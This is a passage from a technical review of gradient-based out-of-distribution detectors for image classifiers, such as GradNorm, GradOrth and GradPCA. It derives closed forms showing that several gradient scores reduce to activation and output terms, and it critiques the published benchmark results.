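Defenders of the gradient view can reasonably reply that gradients led researchers to these scores. Before GradNorm, detectors generally used either the outputs or the features. Huang and colleagues used the chain rule to derive a specific way of combining them, which multiplies the two with absolute values on both sides and no extra parameter to balance them. Igoe and colleagues built their gradient-free scores on that decomposition. The two best scores on the small suite, $V$ and VarSum, also came from gradient formulas, and Igoe and colleagues believed nobody had previously recommended either one.

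This is a strong argument that gradients are a useful source of ideas, but a weaker one for computing them, because replacing $V$ with the energy score needs no backward pass and improved the result on ImageNet.

The chain rule also produces bad scores, such as ExGrad on ImageNet and the gradient norm for the predicted class, as readily as good ones. Experiments showed which product was good, and they would have shown this just as well if someone had written the product down without deriving it.

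One can even write the better product as a gradient norm. The derivative of the energy score $E$ with respect to the logit $f_j$ is $p_j$, so its gradient with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $h_i p_j$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the L1 norm of that gradient is exactly $U$. Differentiating half the squared energy score instead brings in another factor of $E$:

$$\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,(E^2/2)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| = |E|\sum_i |h_i| \sum_j p_j = U\,|E|$$

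So $U$ alone is a last-layer gradient norm, and $U$ times the energy score is another whenever the energy score is positive. Someone could have proposed the second as a gradient method in 2021. The experiments of Igoe and colleagues therefore compare output factors more than they compare gradient scores with non-gradient scores. They refute the idea that the gradient of the KL divergence to the uniform distribution gives special access to useful information.

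Other researchers have reached similar combinations without gradients. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe two such methods in their survey of related work. NCI combines the length of the features with their agreement with the classifier weights. It was motivated by neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network's features to gather tightly around one point per class. NNGuide multiplies a confidence score, such as the energy score, by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images.

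### GradNorm on newer networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide the broadest recent comparison that includes GradNorm, the energy score and many feature-based scores on the same networks. They trained or collected 280 convolutional VGG-13 networks and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers (ViTs) on four small image collections. They also tested 47 pretrained ImageNet networks, including eight ViT-B/16 and DeiT models and six Swin transformers.

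Their main measure is AUGRC, the share of all inputs that a detector wrongly accepts, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. For a fixed mixture of inputs, it ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. Their GradNorm results differ from earlier ones because they left out ID images that the classifier got wrong and tuned the temperature for logit-based scores, which they take to include GradNorm.

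Liang and colleagues also list GradNorm with the logit-based methods. The label is misleading, because logits alone do not determine $U$ in general.

The table summarises how each kind of score performed. A top group contains the scores that rank tests could not distinguish from the best one.

| Networks | GradNorm | Energy score | Feature-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, small collections | Not among the most frequent members of top groups | Among the most frequent under all three training methods | CTM also among the most frequent under all three |
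| Fine-tuned ViT, small collections | In one top group; best in 13% of cases | In no top group | Kernel PCA best in 22% of cases, Residual in 18% |
| 47 ImageNet networks | Not the best single choice for any family of networks | Not the best single choice for any family | Mahalanobis++ best in 34% of cases, NCI in 17% |

CTM is the largest cosine similarity between the feature vector and any class's weights, so it ignores the feature vector's length. The kernel PCA and Residual scores measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Mahalanobis++ is Müller and Hein's length-normalised version of the Mahalanobis score. A case is one network paired with one OOD set.

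GradNorm is thus no longer close to the leading detectors, although the 16-point improvement in 2021 made it look like one. On the ViTs, it was the best of 21 scores in 13% of cases, compared with about 5% for an equal share, and only the two reconstruction scores were best more often. Yet it reached just one top group, for distant OOD images with TinyImageNet as the training set, so it must have ranked poorly in many of the other cases. The energy score reached no top group on these networks, so GradNorm did better in that limited sense.

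On the ImageNet networks, always using the same score performed much worse than trying a random shortlist of about eight scores and keeping the best. Keeping the best isn't possible in practice, because nobody knows in advance which score that is. Still, the result suggests that the right detector depends heavily on the network and the OOD images, so a product that performed best on one ResNet is a weak default.

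### Whether the feature factor explains the decline

Several results point to $U$. Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar photographs often have larger feature norms than familiar ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier similarly argue that, because the energy score and the largest logit both grow with the feature norm, an OOD image with an unusually large norm can score high even if its features don't point toward any class. On VGG-13, these two scores did well when the OOD images were similar to the training images, but scores that depend on direction, such as CTM, became more competitive as the images grew more different.

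The paper claims that this pattern confirms unusual feature length as the main cause. That claim is too strong, because the rankings changed along with the type of image and no experiment varied feature length alone. The paper also describes its geometric explanations as exploratory.

In an experiment on the ViTs that comes closer to an intervention, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rebuilt each image's features from the main directions of the training features for its predicted class, then recomputed the scores. GradNorm improved in 25 of 32 comparisons and reached four top groups instead of one. Rebuilding the features discards activation that has little to do with the predicted class, so the ordinary $U$ plausibly included activation that hid the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. But it also changes the logits, and therefore $V$, so the gain cannot be attributed to $U$ alone.

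NCI, however, includes feature length and was the best score in 17% of the ImageNet cases. Length can therefore be useful in modern networks if a score combines it suitably with direction. NCI also has a parameter tuned for each network, whereas GradNorm has no comparable parameter for adjusting how much $U$ counts.

If larger features on OOD images are the problem, the energy product should degrade more than GradNorm, because feature length enters it twice. Igoe and colleagues tested the product on the kind of ResNet where $U$ is larger on in-distribution images than on OOD images, so their result doesn't show how it would do on a Swin transformer. The 22 scores of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include neither $U$ alone nor its product with the energy score. Measuring $U$, $V$ and both products on their 47 ImageNet networks would show whether the feature factor is the problem.

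## Gradients of earlier layers

The features $h$ determine the last-layer gradient, but backpropagation also produces a gradient for every earlier layer. Those gradients depend on earlier activations, so they could hold information that $h$ has lost, though whether they do depends on the layer.

### Fully connected layers

Take a fully connected layer with incoming activations $a$ and weights $M$. It computes a weighted sum $z_j$ for each of its neurons, and the ReLU then replaces the negative sums with zero. The argument for the last layer carries over, so the gradient is again an outer product and its norm still factors:

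$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial M_{ij}} = a_i\,\delta_j, \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}\right\|_1 = \|a\|_1\,\|\delta\|_1$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the backpropagated error, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_j$. In the last layer, it was simply $(p_j - 1/C)/T$. In earlier layers it becomes

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_j}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

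The derivative $\partial f_k/\partial z_j$ measures how strongly neuron $j$ affects the logit of class $k$. In a ReLU network, it depends on the weights of the later layers and on which of their neurons are active, so it varies between images. The prediction still influences the gradient at every depth, because the last-layer errors appear in every term of the sum.

### The layer just below the last

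The neurons of this layer produce $h$ itself, which makes the error easy to write down:

$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{T}\sum_k W_{jk}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right) & \text{if } h_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the gradient with respect to the features, with the entries for inactive neurons set to zero. It depends only on $p$, the fixed weights $W$ and which entries of $h$ are active, so $h$ determines it. Any information not already in $h$ must come from the other factor, the norm of the incoming activations.

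The norm of the incoming activations, $\|a\|_1$, can differ between two images with identical features. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with $z_1 = a_1 - a_2$ and $z_2 = a_2 - a_1$. The incoming activations (3, 1) and (2, 0) both give $z = (2, -2)$, and so $h = (2, 0)$ after the ReLU. The predictions and errors are the same, but $\|a\|_1$ is 4 for the first image and 2 for the second, so the $L_1$ norm of the weight gradient is twice as large for the first. The gradient norm one layer below the last therefore can't be computed from $h$ alone.

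The new quantity is the feature norm of an earlier layer, which a forward pass already provides. Yu and colleagues' FeatureNorm uses such a norm without computing gradients.

The error factor may even make detection worse. When the network is certain of one class, $\delta_j$ is a fixed number for each active neuron, so $\|\delta\|_1$ is a weighted count of active neurons. Park and colleagues found that unfamiliar images activated more neurons than familiar ones in their CIFAR-10 networks. In such a network, this factor would tend to push GradNorm toward scoring unfamiliar images as familiar.

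Two layers below the last, the error also depends on which entries of $a$ are active. The activations (3, 1) and (2, 0) differ in this way too, so both factors of the gradient can contain information that $h$ lacks. With each further layer down, the error also depends on the on/off pattern of one more layer.

### Convolutions and attention

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each position $s$:

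$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial M} = \sum_s a_s\,\delta_s^\top, \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}\right\|_1 \le \sum_s \|a_s\|_1\,\|\delta_s\|_1 \le \Big(\sum_s \|a_s\|_1\Big)\Big(\sum_s \|\delta_s\|_1\Big)$$

The product of the total absolute activation and the total absolute error is now only an upper bound on the size of the gradient, because terms from different positions can cancel. Suppose one weight is used at two positions, with an activation of 2 at each. Errors of 0.5 and 0.5 give a gradient of 2, while errors of 0.5 and −0.5 give a gradient of zero. The product of the totals is 4 in both cases. The same holds for the weight matrices in a transformer's attention layers, which are applied to every image patch.

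The gradient norm of such a layer therefore depends on where in the image large activations and large errors coincide, which cannot be determined from the two totals.

In one common case, there is still a simple formula. Suppose the network averages the ReLU outputs of its last convolution over $S$ positions to get $h$, and the incoming activations are not negative. All errors for a given filter $j$ then have the same sign, so nothing cancels, and

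$$\left\|\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}\right\|_1 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j \left|\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_j}\right| \sum_{s:\, z_{sj} > 0} \|a_s\|_1$$

For each filter, the inner sum adds up the incoming activation at the positions where the filter is active. We can compute every term from a forward pass, although the sum is not a product of two magnitudes.

Backpropagation computes the gradients of earlier layers using only the weights, the activations stored during the forward pass, and a label derived from the prediction or fixed in advance. An earlier layer's gradient can therefore contain information that $h$ lacks, but none that the full set of activations lacks. A score based on this gradient may still help by condensing millions of activations into one useful number.

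### Detection by depth

Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm from different parts of the ResNetv2-101 on the ImageNet suite. The numbers are percentages averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Gradients used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the image) | 76.41 | 73.52 |
| Block 2 | 76.63 | 74.34 |
| Block 3 | 78.11 | 71.73 |
| Block 4 | 85.11 | 65.07 |
| All parameters | 81.14 | 69.35 |
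| Last layer | 86.31 | 54.70 |

The last layer did best on both measures, though it led block 4 by much more in FPR95 (10.4 points) than in AUROC (1.2 points). Block 4 also beat the energy score, which had an FPR95 of 71.03% and an AUROC of 82.74%. Using all the parameters was worse than using block 4 alone. The L1 norm over the whole network is the sum of the layers' norms, so the layers with the largest gradients contribute the most to it, whether or not they detect out-of-distribution inputs well.

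Huang and colleagues concluded that the last layer "will always yield the best performance", which is more than one network can show. The small suite gives a more mixed picture. Igoe and colleagues tested each gradient score on the last layer and on all layers together (average AUROC in percent):

| Score | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| Squared L2 norm, labels drawn from $p$ | 91.9 | 92.1 |
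| Squared L2 norm times $\log p_k$, summed over labels | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| Squared L2 norm, uniform labels | 88.7 | 86.7 |
| L1 norm, uniform labels | 85.0 | 82.5 |

Adding the earlier layers slightly improved three scores and worsened three. GradNorm's overall decline came from the network trained on MNIST, where its AUROC fell by 6.0 points against SVHN and 8.2 against CIFAR-10. On the other four dataset pairs, using all layers raised its AUROC by about 1.5 points on average.

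With CIFAR-10 as ID and MNIST as OOD, all-layer GradNorm reached 94.3%, compared with 91.3% for the last layer and 92.8% for $V$, the best gradient-free score that Igoe and colleagues tried on that pair. This is one pair out of six, and handwritten digits differ from photographs in simple ways that early layers probably register. Still, on this pair the earlier gradients captured something that the scores computed from $h$ did not.

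### The missing-features hypothesis

Lee and AlRegib's missing-features explanation gives a reason to expect the earlier layers to matter. Suppose a classifier trained on dogs and horses has to fit an image to a label absent from its training data. If the image is familiar, the network already has the features to represent it and only has to learn how they relate to the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, which should require larger weight changes and so produce a larger gradient.

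*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* illustrates the idea with two networks, one trained on the digits 0 and 6 and the other on 0, 6 and 7. When the input is a 1, the second network can use the straight-line feature it learned from the 7, while the first can only approximate the digit with curves and intersections. The paper's formal argument assumes that the learned features are orthogonal and that the network combines them linearly. A ReLU network satisfies neither condition in general.

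A more basic problem is that a gradient measures the slope of the loss at the current weights, not how far the weights would have to move. Where the loss is steep, the weights may need to change only slightly. The network may also need no new features to fit a single image to a label, because changing the last layer alone can be enough, as Igoe and colleagues argued.

The outer product also gives a reason to expect the opposite result. The gradient for a neuron's weights is a multiple of the activations it receives, and it is zero if the neuron is inactive. An image that activates few of the learned features therefore tends to produce small gradients, regardless of what the network would need to learn.

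The main evidence for the hypothesis is still the plot in which a network trained on MNIST had the smallest gradients for MNIST images. Lee and AlRegib found a clearer separation in some parts of that network than in others. The follow-up repeated the comparison and also plotted layer activations and the loss. The gradients separated MNIST from the other datasets, but the activations and losses overlapped. This suggests that the error factor helped, since the size of the activations alone did not separate the images.

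However, each plot shows averages over all the images of a class. Averaging removes much of the variation between images, so two sets of averages can be far apart even when the scores of individual images overlap. MNIST is also an easy case because its grey digits look very different from colour photographs.

The follow-up also reports that the gap was smaller when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and smaller still when it was trained on ImageNet. It attributes this to the richer features networks learn from varied data. But its ImageNet classifier was only 32.06% accurate, compared with 98.24% for the MNIST classifier, so the smaller gap could also be due to poor training.

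On the ImageNet suite, by contrast, familiar images tended to have larger gradients, even in the layers nearest the image. GradNorm treats large gradients as a sign of familiarity, and its AUROC with block 1 gradients was 76.41%. The two results come from different networks, norms and losses, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that large early gradients are not a general sign of missing features.

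### A detector trained on layer-wise gradients

The second network in Lee and AlRegib's detector has two fully connected layers and takes as input one squared gradient norm for each set of weights and biases. They trained it on 40% of the ID and OOD images, validated it on another 40%, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The second network learns how to weight these numbers, which may be why the choice of artificial label matters so little. In the follow-up, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed between 99.82% and 99.90% under nine choices, including using the predicted class alone and replacing the loss with the largest logit. For GradNorm, however, the choice of label matters a great deal.

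The detector does best when the OOD images look very different from the training images. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis column is for a version that combines several layers and needs tuning, which makes it a useful gradient-free comparison.

| OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.51 | 97.10 | 99.90 |
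| LSUN (scenes), corrected version | 89.92 | 91.70 | 92.23 |
| ImageNet, corrected version | 89.60 | 92.59 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.71 | 89.52 | 85.78 |

On CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10, the gradient detector did worse than the MSP, even though the detector was trained on CIFAR-100 images and the MSP needs no training. On a DenseNet, the gradient detector again scored lower than the MSP on CIFAR-100 (82.12% against 87.92%), but it beat the Mahalanobis detector on five of six OOD sets.

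The detector also recognises altered images very well. It distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 images from copies with the mildest of five brightness changes with 98.48% accuracy, compared with 84.10% for the Mahalanobis method. Layer-wise gradients evidently contain detailed information about low-level image properties. This sensitivity is partly a drawback for a detector that should flag only new classes, because a slight change in brightness doesn't change an image's class.

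All these results depend on training the detector on the kind of image it will face. To remove that advantage, Huang and colleagues retrained the detector on the ImageNet suite with uniform random noise in place of real OOD images. Its average FPR95 was 70.15% and its AUROC 78.27%, both much worse than GradNorm's. They called this a fair comparison, but noise is a poor substitute for photographs of unknown plants, and a detector that learns to recognise noise may miss the plants even if the gradients contain the information needed to detect them. Consistent with this, the detector was far behind GradNorm on iNaturalist (an FPR95 of 75.49% against 50.03%) but ahead of it on Textures (43.39% against 61.42%).

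### The BatchGrad test

Igoe and colleagues designed a score, BatchGrad, to test the missing-features hypothesis directly. A network can fit a single image without learning anything general, so they added one correctly labelled training image per class to the loss. To fit the whole batch, the network has to keep a working classifier while accommodating the new image. They argued that if gradients detect missing features, the score should do better with gradients from all layers than with those from the last layer alone.

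Let $g_k$ be the gradient of $\log p_k$ for the test image and $G$ the summed gradient for the training images. The score averages over labels drawn from the prediction, as ExGrad does:

$$S_{\text{BatchGrad}} = \sum_k p_k\,\|g_k + G\|_1$$

The all-layer version had an average AUROC of 78.7% and the last-layer version 92.5%, which Igoe and colleagues took as evidence against the hypothesis. The results for each pair (in percent) give a different picture:

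| Trained on | OOD images | BatchGrad, last layer | BatchGrad, all layers | ExGrad, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 85.1 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.0 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.1 | 50.2 | 91.8 |

Almost the whole gap between the all-layer and last-layer versions comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version performed at about chance level. On the other four pairs, the averages are 92.9% for all layers and 92.8% for the last layer.

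The two results at chance level probably reflect a fault in the score or its implementation, because all-layer ExGrad worked normally on the same network and images. The formula could produce such a result because the gradients $g_k$, weighted by $p_k$, always average to zero. If every entry of $G$ is larger in absolute value than the corresponding entry of every $g_k$, the signs never change, the $g_k$ cancel, and the score equals $\|G\|_1$ for every test image. However, the last-layer results closely match ExGrad, which suggests that $G$ was small in that layer and counts against this explanation. Whether the fault is in the score or its implementation, the two figures would not be evidence about early layers.

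Apart from the two failures, BatchGrad was within 1.5 points of the corresponding ExGrad result on every pair. BatchGrad is the same as ExGrad when $G$ is zero, and a network that already fits its training images will produce a $G$ close to zero. The training images were supposed to make the test stricter but hardly changed the score, so the experiment adds little evidence about the hypothesis beyond what ExGrad had already provided.

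### Whether earlier gradients add to the last layer

In the depth comparisons, the gradient norm of earlier layers is usually a weaker score than that of the last layer. A weaker score can still improve a stronger one if their errors differ, as $U$ does for $V$ on the ImageNet suite despite its lower AUROC. The gradients of block 1 had a higher AUROC than $U$ (76.41% against 74.65%), so their low AUROC alone is not a reason to discard them.

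Summing the norms of all layers, as the all-parameter scores do, is a poor test of this because it fixes how much each layer counts. A proper test would combine earlier-layer gradients with the best last-layer scores and fit their relative weights to data.

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) came close to such a test in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers on handwritten digits. For each image, they used the predicted class as the label and summarized each layer's gradient with statistics such as its norms, minimum and maximum. They then trained a second classifier on these summaries and the entropy of the prediction to tell correct predictions from mistakes, using only digits for training. At test time, they also used this classifier to detect letters, grey CIFAR-10 images and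 noise.

With one form of regularised logistic regression, the AUROC on letters rose from 88.44% for entropy alone to 89.34%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 99.42% to 99.23%, and on noise the gain was well within the variation between networks. The early layers helped a small neural network tell correct predictions from mistakes, but they did not help logistic regression do so. Oberdiek and colleagues concluded that only a non-linear classifier could use the information in those layers, although their neural network did no better than the MSP overall.

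The gains are small and come from very simple networks. The experiment also does not test the second classifier with the layers' activations in place of their gradients, so it cannot show whether the gains came from the gradients or the activations.

That control matters because the evidence on intermediate activations is mixed. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested the layers of several pretrained networks one at a time and found that a single intermediate layer gave at best marginal and inconsistent improvements over the final one. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved detection by grouping several layers, but they also trained those layers with an additional loss, so their method is not post hoc.

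An experiment that separates the possibilities would train the same small classifier on three sets of inputs, computed from the same network and images:

- the logarithms of $U$ and $V$, together with the energy score;
- the same inputs plus the log activation norm of every earlier layer;
- all of these plus the log gradient norm of every earlier layer.

The logarithms let even a linear classifier reproduce GradNorm's ranking. The comparison should also include a non-linear classifier, given what Oberdiek and colleagues found. Each classifier should be trained on some OOD collections and tested on others, so that it cannot rely on memorising the style of one collection.

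If activation norms improve detection and gradient norms add nothing, the earlier layers are useful but backpropagation is unnecessary. If gradient norms improve on activation norms, then the errors, or the way they line up with activations across the image, contain useful information that the simpler summaries miss. Testing whether $h$ lacks that information would also require giving the classifier all of $h$ and checking whether the gain remains.

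## Scores that use the direction of gradients or training-set gradients

A norm measures a gradient's size and ignores its direction. Two images with the same $U$ and $V$ get the same GradNorm score even if they activate different features. Several newer detectors use the direction, usually by comparing an image's gradient with gradients or activations stored from the training set, and some reportedly perform much better than GradNorm.

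An improvement over GradNorm does not show that the gradient was needed, because the stored training statistics could explain the improvement. Judging these methods requires knowing which gradient and label they use, what they store, and whether a formula in the activations and $p$ gives the same score. The most useful evidence is a comparison with the same statistic computed from activations alone.

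### What direction adds in the last layer

Write the last-layer gradient as $G = h e^\top$, where $e$ holds the errors $(p_j - q_j)/T$ for whatever label $q$ the method uses. Suppose the features of the training images lie mostly in a subspace, a limited set of directions. Let $P$ be the projector onto it, the matrix that removes everything outside the subspace from a feature vector. Projecting the feature side of the gradient gives

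$$PG = (Ph)\,e^\top, \qquad \|PG\|_2 = \|Ph\|_2\,\|e\|_2$$

The projected gradient norm therefore splits into two factors, as GradNorm does. $\|Ph\|_2$ measures how much of the image's activation lies along directions that are common in training, and $\|e\|_2$ is an output factor. For the uniform label,

$$\|e\|_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{C}}$$

which rises with confidence.

Some methods use the angle between the gradient and its projection instead. The cosine of this angle is

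$$\frac{\|PG\|_2}{\|G\|_2} = \frac{\|Ph\|_2}{\|h\|_2}$$

The error cancels, so this score depends on neither the label nor the prediction. It is a statistic of the features alone.

The three images from the earlier worked example show the difference. Assume that training images hardly use the second feature, so $P$ sets it to zero and keeps the other three.

| Image | $h$ | $\lVert Ph\rVert_2$ | $\lVert e\rVert_2$ | Projected gradient norm | Cosine |
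|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, confident | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 2.45 | 0.69 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar, confident | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar, hesitant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

GradNorm ranked the unfamiliar image above the one with the less confident prediction. Both new scores rank the unfamiliar image last, and the improvement comes entirely from $P$, which requires only a forward pass over training images.

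Other methods compare an image's gradient with individual training gradients or with class averages. For two images with features $h$ and $h'$ and errors $e$ and $e'$, the inner product of the gradients is

$$\langle G, G' \rangle = (h \cdot h')(e \cdot e')$$

so the cosine similarity between two last-layer gradients is the cosine similarity of the features times that of the errors. Two images whose features are orthogonal have orthogonal gradients, whatever the network predicts for them. Keeping the direction can't supply information that $h$ lacks, but it can use much more of what $h$ contains than $U$ and $V$ do.

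### Projecting onto the training features

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023) proposed a score of exactly this form in *GradOrth*. For ImageNet, they collect the network's features for ten random training images per class. They then use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, to find enough directions to account for 97% of the features' total squared length. The score is the L2 norm of the test image's last-layer gradient after projection onto these directions.

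They derive the gradient as the error vector times the activations, so the score has the closed form $\|Ph\|_2\|e\|_2$ and needs no backpropagation. They do not specify the artificial label when describing the score. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the uniform label when they reimplemented the method in *GradPCA*, for consistency with the original.

Behpour and colleagues define their score as the length of the gradient's projection, which depends on both the output factor and the size of the features. They explain the score, however, using the angle between the gradient and its projection, where a large angle marks an unfamiliar image. If the score were that angle, both factors would cancel.

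On the ImageNet suite with a ResNet-50, GradOrth did far better than GradNorm (figures in percent):

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 40.29 | 87.34 |
| GradOrth without SVD | 32.69 | 90.67 |
| ASH-B | 22.73 | 95.06 |
| GradOrth, all layers | 20.35 | 95.23 |
| GradOrth | 18.57 | 96.31 |

ASH-B uses no gradients. It removes most of an image's activations and computes the score from the rest. GradOrth's FPR95 is about 4 points lower than ASH-B's and almost 22 points lower than GradNorm's.

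The version without SVD projects onto the space of all the collected features instead of their main directions. With 1,000 classes there are 10,000 feature vectors of 2,048 entries each, which probably span every direction. In that case $P$ removes nothing, and the score is the L2 version of GradNorm. Adding SVD lowers FPR95 from 32.69% to 18.57%, so this drop measures the benefit of the feature subspace. It also lowers FPR95 from 38.58% to 27.65% on a MobileNet and from 41.41% to 33.35% on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

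The error factor's contribution is unknown. Behpour and colleagues report ablations of the SVD, the norm, the layers and the number of stored images, but they do not test $\|Ph\|_2$ alone or $\|Ph\|_2/\|h\|_2$. Testing either would show whether a gradient-derived factor improves on the projected activations. They could also have multiplied $\|Ph\|_2$ by the energy score, as Igoe and colleagues did with $U$.

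In the norm ablation, GradOrth performed best with L2 among six exponents, whereas GradNorm had performed best with L1. Behpour and colleagues say L2 does better because it takes information equally from all dimensions, the same reason Huang and colleagues gave for preferring L1. A simpler explanation is that projection mixes the features. The entries of $Ph$ are no longer activations of single neurons, so the sum of their absolute values has no clear meaning, while the L2 norm is still the length of the vector inside the subspace.

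### A gradient method that may be PCA on activations

Seleznova and colleagues start from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the table of inner products between the gradients of different images. In well-trained classifiers, gradients tend to be similar within a class and dissimilar across classes, which makes the table roughly block-diagonal. Training gradients should therefore lie close to a subspace with about one dimension per class.

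GradPCA works as follows:

1. Reduce the network's outputs to a single number for each image, so that there is one gradient per image and no label to choose.
2. Average these gradients within each class of the training set and subtract the overall mean.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the class averages vary most.
4. For a new image, subtract the same mean from its gradient and compute the fraction of the remaining length that lies in those directions.

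A higher fraction means a more familiar image. By default, the method uses only the weights of the final classifier.

The closed form depends on the first step, which the paper describes in two ways. In the description of the method, this step takes the largest logit. In the experimental section it averages the logits, and in the implementation notes it sums them. Averaging and summing give the same score because the score is a ratio.

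If the logits are summed, each class's logit contributes one copy of $h$, so the gradient is $h$ repeated $C$ times. The copies cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$s(x) = \frac{\|P(h - \bar h)\|_2}{\|h - \bar h\|_2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the class-mean features and $P$ projects onto the main directions of the centred class means. This is PCA on the activations. The predicted distribution does not appear in the formula at all.

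If the method uses the gradient of the largest logit, that gradient has $h$ in the column of the predicted class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the network also classifies every training image correctly, and we ignore centring, which matters little with many classes. Each class's average gradient is then nonzero only in that class's column, so only the average for class $c$ overlaps with the new image's gradient. The score becomes the absolute cosine similarity between $h$ and the mean feature vector of class $c$. This is closely related to CTM, which uses the class weights instead of the class means.

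Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients suit this kind of detector better than activations because they have many more dimensions, so an unfamiliar image is less likely to fall into the training subspace by chance. The argument fails for the summed logits, because copying a vector 1,000 times adds no new directions. For the largest logit, the extra dimensions only encode which class the network predicted. The kernel is then automatically block-diagonal, since two images with different predicted classes have gradients in different columns. The argument could still hold for earlier layers, and Seleznova and colleagues found that the best set of weights to differentiate with respect to varied between networks.

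Their theory gives no reason to prefer gradients either. They prove that if the representations of all ID images lie in a subspace, any image whose representation has a component outside it must be OOD, provided the representation is continuous at that image. They note that the representation can be logits, activations or gradients.

In practice, one has to estimate the subspace from data. Their second theorem says that an image is certainly OOD if the squared fraction of its representation inside the estimated subspace is below

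$$1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C - \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated covariance matrix, and $\lambda_C$ is the size of the weakest of the $C$ true directions. With $\lambda_C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.78. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the bound is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Gradient PCA against activation PCA

Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA with other gradient methods and two PCA methods that use activations. Revisited PCA measures the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main directions. CoRP does something similar after transforming the features non-linearly. The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC in percent for three networks, two of which were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned.

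| Score | Computed from | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | gradients | 27.9 / 94.0 | 66.2 / 82.1 | 36.6 / 90.2 |
| GradOrth | gradients | 31.8 / 92.9 | 95.9 / 66.1 | 35.0 / 90.3 |
| Revisited PCA | activations | 30.1 / 92.6 | 64.4 / 74.9 | 44.8 / 87.4 |
| CoRP | activations | 23.1 / 95.4 | 56.1 / 78.8 | 60.1 / 78.7 |

Neither kind of method wins consistently. On CIFAR-100, CoRP beats GradPCA on both measures. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradPCA has the higher AUROC, but the share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold is 10 percentage points lower for CoRP. On the ImageNet network trained from scratch, GradPCA is well ahead of both activation methods. Seleznova and colleagues emphasise GradPCA's steady performance, and it had the highest average AUROC across their six main benchmarks.

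These comparisons do not isolate the effect of using gradients, because GradPCA also builds its subspace from class averages, whereas the two activation methods do not use class labels. None of the detectors in the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet comparisons applies GradPCA's procedure directly to $h$. If the experiments did average the logits, applying it to $h$ would reproduce GradPCA exactly, and the table compares three ways of doing PCA on activations.

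GradOrth's FPR95 of 95.9% on the pretrained ImageNet network also needs explaining, since random scores would do about as well. The network's confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly, with an AUROC of only 61.7% for the MSP. On the network trained from scratch, where the MSP and energy score reached AUROCs of 71.5% and 83.9%, GradOrth matched GradPCA.

One possible reason is that GradOrth multiplies its subspace score by an output factor and by the length of the features, both of which cancel in GradPCA's ratio. This explanation applies only if the reimplementation kept GradOrth's original, unnormalised score. The two methods also build their subspaces differently, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

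### Gradients of the whole network

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the gradients of all layers, which in general cannot be computed from $h$ and $p$ alone. They differentiate the energy score, which needs no label. The last-layer gradient is $h p^\top$ up to sign. For an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is an outer product of incoming activations and backpropagated errors, as with GradNorm.

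They normalise the gradient with training-set statistics and project it onto a small subspace, either the main PCA directions or the average gradient of each class. Ignoring the normalisation, and for fully connected layers, the coordinate for one class is an average over that class's training images of

$$\sum_{\text{layers}} (a \cdot a')(\delta \cdot \delta')$$

where $a$ and $\delta$ are the layer's incoming activations and errors for the new image, and $a'$ and $\delta'$ those for the training image. A coordinate is thus large if the new image resembles the class in both respects at many layers.

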